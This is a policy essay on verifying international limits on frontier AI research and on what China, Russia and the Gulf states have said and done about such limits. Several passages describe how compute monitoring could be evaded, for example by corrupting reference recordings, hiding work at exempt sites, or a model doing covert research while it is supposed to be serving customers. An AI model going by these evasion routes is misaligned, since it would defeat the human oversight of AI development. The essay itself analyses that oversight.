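Engineers have begun to test individual tools. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the electric current flowing into a chip with recordings of approved work. The system flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, but it was less reliable when hidden work ran alongside permitted work. On its scale of how unusual the current looked, approved work scored 0.39 to 0.68, while hidden work, openly declared training and non-AI work scored 0.66 to 0.71. The ranges overlap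 slightly, so inspectors would have to accept some false alarms or miss some violations. A hostile operator would also have good reason to corrupt the reference recordings, which can make the system fail without warning.

A trial with Google shows how hard it is to remove the inspected company from its own inspection. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the evaluation organisation AVERI tested a small Gemini model inside a protected computing environment. Both sides had to approve each job and agreed in advance who would receive the result. This protection increased the computing needed by less than 5 per cent. But replacing all of Google's private code with public code was too much work, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. Google's own services also signed and checked the report that the protected environment was genuine. AVERI accepted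 this reliance on Google, but the Chinese and American governments would be unlikely to accept the same reliance on each other's companies.

Outside evaluators now work inside the two leading American laboratories. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that would work inside the company. They publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

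These arrangements can show how much access evaluators need, how often honest records contain mistakes and how much their work disrupts a laboratory. They can also help with disputes over procedure. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* argues that two sides, whether METR and a friendly laboratory or two hostile governments, must agree on what a monitoring system should do and what happens when it makes a mistake.

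Evaluations of Anthropic and OpenAI show very little about how well evaluators would do against a state trying to deceive them. Both companies invited their evaluators in and want the public to trust the results. If either company lied, employees could resign and talk to journalists, and investors could sue. A hostile government could keep a second set of records, alter the cables before inspectors arrived, or put its best researchers in a building the evaluators never saw. It could also threaten employees who spoke to evaluators.

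A more useful trial would pay a skilled team to cheat. The American and British governments, for example, could let one country's intelligence service hide forbidden work in a data centre while the other's inspectors looked for it. Baker and colleagues want such adversarial tests, and expect that people will be able to get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The trial's result would still depend on the cheating team's money and time, and a government seeking a decisive lead in AI would have more of both.

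### Better monitors or simpler limits

More capable monitoring will not necessarily make an agreement easier to reach because, as Daley describes, fear of espionage and suspicion of cheating reinforce each other. For example, the Chinese army might rent a few servers in a data centre, and Beijing might refuse to let American devices record their traffic. Inspectors would then be unable to account for, say, 5 per cent of the site's capacity, and senators who oppose the agreement would demand that the devices cover everything. Chinese officers would take this as proof that Washington had wanted their secrets all along, and would withdraw more servers from inspection.

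Better software may not help, because it would also reveal more secrets, which is the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model. To ease this problem, the draft agreement would allow more automated methods and less foreign access at military sites, but a government that wanted to hide research could then put it at those sites.

Systems like Cankaya's are meant to break this cycle by giving inspectors only a short answer about whether the declared work was genuine. That would help a lot if both sides believed that nothing else could leak. But a government would have to trust its own engineers when they said that a rival with far more experience of the chip had not found a way round the protection. Chinese officials might be especially reluctant to accept that assurance for equipment based on American designs.

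Scher and colleagues instead propose an agreement that, in its early years, does not depend on finished monitoring technology. They argue that it would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect today. Where inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing, the operator must turn them off, and inspectors stay to make sure that they remain off. A large site draws very little power when its chips are off, so an inspector with a power meter could easily confirm a shutdown without learning anything about the site's earlier work. In the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, likewise expects that a pause on training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

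Shutting down the chips largely avoids Daley's problem, since inspectors can learn few secrets from a machine that is not running. But companies, hospitals and government offices would lose much of the AI they use, and the owners of the data centres would lose their income. Long before five years had passed, both governments would come under pressure to turn the chips back on. A shutdown therefore suits a short emergency better than a long slowdown.

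As a compromise between a shutdown and full monitoring, inspectors could replace the fast cables between servers with slow ones. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together have to exchange much more data than chips that only run one, so slow cables would make training impractical but still let the chips serve customers. Inspectors could check the cables by sight, without reading the data that passes through them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that developers would need at least a year to find new algorithms that worked under limits like these, unless AI was doing much of the research. That exception matters a great deal now that AI writes most of the code at some leading laboratories. Slow cables would also not stop a model from thinking about new training methods while it was supposed to be answering customers.

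Low-technology inspection could enforce a near-total halt to declared training now, though with serious drawbacks. It could not enforce Larsen and Dean's 15 per cent cap on research against a government determined to cheat, because inspectors would need to know what each computing job was for. Finding that out would require monitoring detailed enough to make governments fear spying.

### When the monitors watch the scientists

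An authoritarian government could also use this monitoring against its own people. The draft agreement would require every country to set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in fields close to restricted research and punishes anyone who breaks the rules. In China, the agency would answer to the Communist Party, and it could cite an international agreement when it questioned a scientist, searched a laptop or refused permission to publish.

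Some of these tools could easily be used for other purposes. Software that searches researchers' messages for forbidden algorithms can also search them for criticism of Xi. A register of research plans would show officials which academics were working on censorship or surveillance, and prepublication review would let them block the results. The definition of restricted research will always be unclear at the edges, so a prosecutor could probably find an apparent violation in an unpopular scientist's files. Foreign inspectors might even count a resulting conviction as evidence that China was enforcing the agreement.

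Scher lists political repression among the main risks of these methods and thinks some of them would need extremely careful design. One of the 28 proposals is sting operations, in which investigators pretend to recruit scientists for a covert project and catch those who accept. A security service could likewise pose as the inspectors' confidential reporting line and arrest the people who used it. After hearing of a single case, few researchers would trust the real line. Repression would then remove the best source of information about covert projects, so other governments have a practical reason to care about it as well as a moral one.

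Scher and colleagues answer the charge that their agreement would encourage authoritarian rule by comparing it with the present course. They argue that if a private company builds an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people could gain more power than any government has ever had. This is a serious reason to want restraint, but it does not settle which monitoring methods to choose. A badly drafted rule could still put a Chinese researcher in prison, and that harm would be no smaller because the alternative might have been worse.

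As with the terms of a limit, monitoring machines is safer than monitoring people. A power meter records no names, and a hash of a data centre's traffic cannot be used to find out who criticised the leadership. Automated code review is more dangerous, but sending only a narrow finding to a joint team of inspectors greatly reduces the danger. Monitoring software on researchers' own devices is the hardest to justify, because the state that controls the device could read everything on it. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action taken through the monitoring system.

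As safeguards, governments could promise in the agreement to use monitoring data only to check compliance, to publish the research rules in full, and to tell the other parties whenever they arrested someone for restricted research. Inspectors could ask to see the evidence and speak to the accused in private. But a government could still charge its critics with tax fraud or spying, as authoritarian governments often do, and foreign inspectors would have no right to see the files in those cases.

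## What authoritarian governments have said and done about limiting AI

Every method of monitoring AI research requires a government to let the monitors in, and no government has yet opened its AI laboratories to another country's inspectors. Outsiders therefore have to infer what China, Russia and the Gulf states would accept by looking at their statements and behavior. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than speeches about human control. Rules that burden a country's own companies slow its growth somewhat, and foreign inspection would expose its secrets. China's record so far consists mostly of speeches and proposals, along with a substantial body of domestic rules.

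### Before the calls for pacing

In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. Later that month American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first talks devoted to AI. McGuire recalls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent technical experts to describe the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. McGuire led American AI policy towards China at the National Security Council under President Biden and now wants much tighter controls, so this is one side's account.

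In September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a non-binding blueprint on military AI at a summit in Seoul. China attended but did not endorse it. Two months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China gave up very little by agreeing, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision and neither offered a way to verify the pledge. But Beijing did agree, six months after Washington had publicly asked for the commitment. McGuire calls the pledge sensible but doubts that it is a model for agreements that would constrain China's AI development.

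On 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Most of the plan's 13 points are about spreading AI through more computing infrastructure, open-source software, shared data and help for poorer countries. On safety, it recommends using common testing methods, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies. It proposes no limits on what models can do or on the research behind them.

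### The replies of September 2026

The first reply from China's foreign ministry to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, told reporters on 14 September that "fear-mongering" and confrontation would only disrupt global governance, according to People's Daily Online's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports a longer and milder answer from Guo a day later. He said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control, that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. He did not say whether China would slow down.

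That same weekend China's minister of state security published an essay on the dangers of AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the essay listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. The essay is somewhat better evidence of what the leadership fears than a press briefing for foreign reporters, because the minister runs the civilian intelligence service and was probably writing mainly for Chinese officials. However, AI could threaten the regime in several ways, and if the Party mostly fears that dissidents or foreign agencies will use AI against it, it has a reason to censor and monitor AI services but little reason to slow research.

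On 14 September Chinese authorities also released AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. According to Guo, it updates the official list of AI risks and recommends technical and administrative measures against them. The authorities had published the first two versions in September 2024 and September 2025, so the third probably wasn't a response to Amodei. The 2025 version already discussed loss of human control. The frameworks are advisory and restrain companies only when regulators turn them into binding standards or rules.

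### The dialogue and the incident channel

Beijing was already talking to Washington about AI when it rejected the essay. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two countries' trade teams had discussed AI. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reported that China's official list of outcomes from Xi's visit to Washington that week confirmed the incident channel and put the next round of the AI dialogue in November.

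The White House described the same agreement slightly differently. Berkowitz reports that the White House expected the next meeting "by November" and said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text still called it AI. This difference is unimportant, but a treaty limiting "capabilities research" would need both governments to publish the same definition of that term.

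Beijing gave few further details. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the first meeting would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The foreign ministry suggested asking the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* ("When will the US-China AI dialogue first meet?"). In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. As of 17 November the talks had still not taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

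Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records Xi's call for more communication about AI risks but does not mention a session of the dialogue. It is unclear from the public record whether the November round took place. Officials may have met quietly, as they often do. If they missed the date, both governments broke a small promise, which would be weak evidence about China in particular.

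The incident channel could eventually provide better evidence. Agreeing to it was easy, but using it could embarrass Beijing, which would have to tell Washington that a Chinese model had got out of control. China's record with other channels is discouraging. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese leaders have tended to cut off contact when relations are bad, which is when a warning about an AI incident would matter most.

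### The understanding on military AI

The agreement on military AI that Bessent announced after Shenzhen is vague about which military decisions it covers. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any" military decisions that AI makes. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes a further remark that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a minor clash would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

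Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention a military agreement. By that account, Xi said only that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Beijing may have left the agreement out, but because only one side has described it in public, Chinese officials could later say that Xi had accepted nothing beyond this general phrase. That makes the agreement weak even as a pledge.

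Before Trump's visit to Beijing earlier in the year, McGuire wrote that nuclear weapons were probably the only military area where the United States and China would both give up the advantages of AI. Bessent's account counts slightly against this prediction. If it is right, Xi has now accepted a broader principle, though it does not clearly require the Chinese army to change anything.

### Hong Kong and the reply of 8 December

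On 30 November Amodei and Altman published new essays about the pace of AI. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Altman said that OpenAI had also slowed down. Three prominent Chinese experts responded two days later at a forum in Hong Kong. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) summarises their remarks, which the South China Morning Post reported.

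Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions based on "one concern or another". But Gao made an exception for systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, with strict safety rules like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, was more worried and warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it.

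Gao was not speaking for the government, but someone in that position is unlikely to contradict its policy in public. An AI system that redesigned its successor might fall within Gao's exception, so a negotiator could try to build a limit on automated AI research from it. Extending that limit to a general slowdown, which Gao plainly opposes, would be much harder.

On 8 December a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether China agreed to a coordinated slowdown in AI development. *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？* ("Does China agree to slow AI development together?"; Zhang, 2026) reports that the spokesperson, Mao Ning, neither accepted nor refused. Mao said the ministry had noted the remarks, and that governments should calibrate regulation carefully and improve safeguards against loss of control. Mao added that China supported in-depth exchanges and practical cooperation on AI safety at the United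 Nations and in other multilateral forums.

Most of Mao's reply repeated Guo's answer of 15 September. Mao did not repeat the charge of fear-mongering, which may mean that Beijing had softened or only that it had settled on a standard reply. Beijing could have given this answer whether it was privately interested in a slowdown or had ruled one out. The reply shows that Beijing has not officially agreed to slow down, but it is not a refusal either.

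### What Washington has refused

Chinese officials know that the American government has not offered a slowdown either. In February 2025 China signed the joint statement of an AI summit in Paris, while the United States and Britain declined. That September a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A year later, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Trump played down the need for a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins".

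These refusals make Chinese support for global rules weaker evidence that Beijing would accept limits. Xi can call for safeguards without risk as long as Washington is certain to reject any that would bind both countries. If Washington offered such safeguards, Beijing would have to accept them or give up its claim to be the more responsible power.

The United States has also continued to organise its allies against China. In November 2026 it signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Zeng (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* ("Foreign ministry: the two sides remain in touch about the leaders' meeting") that Mao, when asked about the agreement, called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed and exclusive groups.

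| Cost to the government | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Speeches on human control; support for UN rules | Statements about shared risks |
| Small | Nuclear pledge, AI dialogue, incident channel | The same three |
| Moderate | Binding rules on public AI services | Temporary limits on releasing some models |
| High | No verified limit on research, no foreign inspectors in laboratories | The same |

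The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI do not belong in the table, because the companies bore the losses rather than the American government. Beijing has little reason to treat the delays as a commitment by that government, which could still urge both companies to speed up.

### Why Beijing distrusts arms control

McGuire writes that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Some believe Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire also points out that Chinese leaders never experienced anything like the Cuban missile crisis, after which Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements within a year.

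In 1963 China denounced the Limited Test Ban Treaty as a fraud by countries that already had the bomb, and it tested its first nuclear weapon the following year. It has since refused to join three-way nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. A country with few warheads protects them partly by hiding them, so inspections could help a stronger rival more than they help the country being inspected.

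If China declared all its AI chips to American inspectors, Washington would learn which ones smugglers had brought in and could use the serial numbers to trace the sellers. An honest declaration would therefore help the United States tighten the export controls that Beijing most wants removed. Beijing would find it difficult to check an American promise not to use the declarations this way, so it might well insist that Washington lift some of the controls first.

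McGuire calls China's compliance with its arms-control promises poor. In 1992, for example, China gave a written assurance that it would observe international limits on missile exports. The United States imposed sanctions the next year, accusing Chinese entities of sending missile parts to Pakistan, and Beijing denied breaking its word. But China has also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and accepted hundreds of routine inspections under it. The obligations are too different to compare directly, but China's willingness to accept those inspections shows that its distrust of arms control is not absolute.

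### Scholars who doubt the offer and scientists who want limits

*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, is the most detailed Chinese reading of the American proposals. It notes that Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock-market listing on 1 June, published its essay about a possible pause on 4 June and released two new models on 9 June. Investors had just valued the company at $965 billion. According to the paper, the essay's warnings about the abilities of Anthropic's models also served as advertising.

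The Fudan centre also doubts that anyone could verify a pause, for much the same reasons as Western sceptics. It adds that in May 2026 eight American technology firms agreed to put AI on classified military networks, where outsiders would see even less. It expects American military secrecy to hide violations, and American opponents of a pause make almost the same argument about China.

Many of the critics the Fudan centre cites are American, including the investor David Sacks and the computer scientist Yann LeCun. The doubts are therefore not unique to China, and better terms from Washington would not remove all of them.

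Some of China's best-known scientists have called for much stricter limits on AI than their government has. In 2023 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences backed an open letter that asked for a six-month pause on the largest training runs. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, joined Western researchers in Beijing to propose "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In October 2025 Yao and other Chinese researchers signed an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

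Xi sent Yao a letter of praise three months after the Beijing meeting, so scientists can evidently support limits without losing official favour. But most of the signatories are senior academics, and the Party and the companies would decide whether to slow a Chinese laboratory. The authorities have also become more protective of those companies' staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, so the guarantee of free travel suggested earlier looks harder to obtain.

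### What Chinese people tell pollsters

In surveys, people in China are consistently more optimistic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 poll by the research company Ipsos, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos recruited its Chinese respondents from an online panel and warns that they are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. The question was also about products, and people who like an AI assistant may still want companies to be more careful about building a superintelligence.

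In April 2023, Zeng's Center for Long-term AI asked more directly about restraint, surveying 566 people in China on the open letter that Zeng had signed. About 27 per cent supported a pause of at least six months on models more powerful than GPT-4, and 6 per cent wanted to pause all research on large models. About 91 per cent supported compulsory ethics and safety rules for large models that serve the public. The survey is now old, and its sample was small and not nationally representative. Still, the results suggest that safety rules attract far more support than a pause, so campaigners should not cite support for rules as evidence of support for a pause.

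Censorship affects these results in two ways. People may hide opinions that could get them into trouble, and they may never have heard arguments the authorities suppress. Researchers can partly measure the first problem with a list experiment. They give half the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, then ask only how many statements each person agrees with, so no one has to say which ones. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement.

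Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments to study support for the Communist Party. Over 90 per cent of respondents expressed support when asked directly, but the list experiments estimated support at between 50 and 70 per cent. AI is a much less dangerous subject to discuss, and in 2023 there was no official line on pausing it. Since September 2026, respondents have known that the foreign ministry called the slowdown campaign fear-mongering, so a direct question today would partly measure their willingness to disagree with the government.

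Chinese leaders don't have to follow public opinion when deciding on a treaty. Opinion would matter more for enforcement, because engineers who believed in the limit would be more likely to obey it and report violations.

### Can Beijing make its own companies comply?

China's leadership can restrain a large company very quickly. In November 2020, two days before the financial company Ant Group was due to list its shares, regulators halted the listing, which would have been the largest in history. The next year the government ordered private tutoring companies that taught school subjects to become non-profits, and most of the industry collapsed. An order to shut a frontier laboratory's main data centre would probably work just as fast.

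China also has more binding rules on AI services than most countries. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow content rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. These rules delay products and cost companies money, so they show that Beijing will give up some speed for control. But they exempt research and development that companies do not offer to the public. A laboratory can train a very capable model and use it internally without being subject to these rules, and a research limit would cover that work.

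The Chinese government's main economic goal for AI is to spread its use. In August 2025 it set a target of over 90 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2030. A cap on research would conflict with this goal less than a cap on deployment would, so Beijing has some room to accept a research limit, if it ever wanted one.

The ban on Bitcoin mining gives a better idea of how well China could control scattered computing. Miners run specialised chips around the clock, and Chinese authorities began closing their sites in the spring of 2021. Using data from groups of miners, Cambridge University researchers estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to zero that July. By January 2022, four months after a nationwide ban, it was back at about 21 per cent. At that level, miners in China would have been using roughly 2 gigawatts, about 13 times as much power as a cluster of 100,000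 H100s.

Some of this change may not have been real, because miners can disguise their location. Mining is also easier to hide than frontier training, since the machines barely need to communicate and can be spread over thousands of sites. In this respect it is more like small AI experiments. The authorities closed the biggest mines within weeks, but many people kept mining illegally for money despite the country's extensive surveillance.

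Provincial governments are another weak point. Their officials win promotion partly by producing economic growth, and many provincial governments subsidise local AI companies and data centres. During China's campaign against air pollution, some local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. In Xi'an in 2016, environmental officials stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality monitors. Compliance improved after Beijing sent inspection teams that did not answer to the provinces.

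Chinese factories also broke an environmental treaty that Beijing had agreed to enforce. The Montreal Protocol required China to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, by 2010. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that worldwide emissions had risen since about 2012. Researchers using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan then traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Hebei and Shandong, where manufacturers were using the gas to make insulating foam. After foreign pressure and a domestic crackdown, emissions from the region returned to their earlier level by 2019.

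There is no sign that China's leaders ordered those violations, and they stopped them fairly quickly after foreign scientists publicized them. An AI agreement could allow for such cases by giving a government a fixed time to close an illegal project before other parties treated it as a breach by the state. The deadline would have to be short, because a few months of illegal AI research could be worth far more than a few months of illegal foam production. Sensors outside China also detected the gas, but no comparable method exists for detecting a small AI experiment.

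In November 2018 the world learned that He Jiankui, a rogue researcher in Shenzhen, China, had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls. A court later sent him to prison for three years, and the government tightened its rules. He had wanted recognition and publicised the work himself. A researcher who wanted only to improve an AI model would have much less reason to publicise it.

### Russia and the Gulf states

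Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In November 2023 he told a Moscow conference that it was impossible to ban AI. Russia has also opposed international limits on military AI. In December 2024, 166 countries supported a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The resolution only arranged further consultations, so opposing it gained Russia little and isolated it. That makes the vote better evidence of Russia's attitude than a speech would be. Because Russia has no frontier AI laboratory, its vote is less of an obstacle to restraining AI research than a similar vote by China would be.

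The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia joined China, the United States and others in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but neither has proposed slowing AI development. The UAE's minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, has compared excessive regulation of AI to the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on the printing press, which he blames for the region's decline.

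The Gulf states' conduct is more informative, because they have made real concessions to obtain American chips. G42, the leading AI company in the UAE, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each if they met strict security and reporting requirements. These requirements were meant mainly to keep the chips away from China and do not limit research. But they gave Washington some control over how two monarchies run their data centres, and an AI agreement could add a limit on training to them. This would work only while the Gulf states depended on American chips. If China could sell them good substitutes, China would have to join the agreement too.
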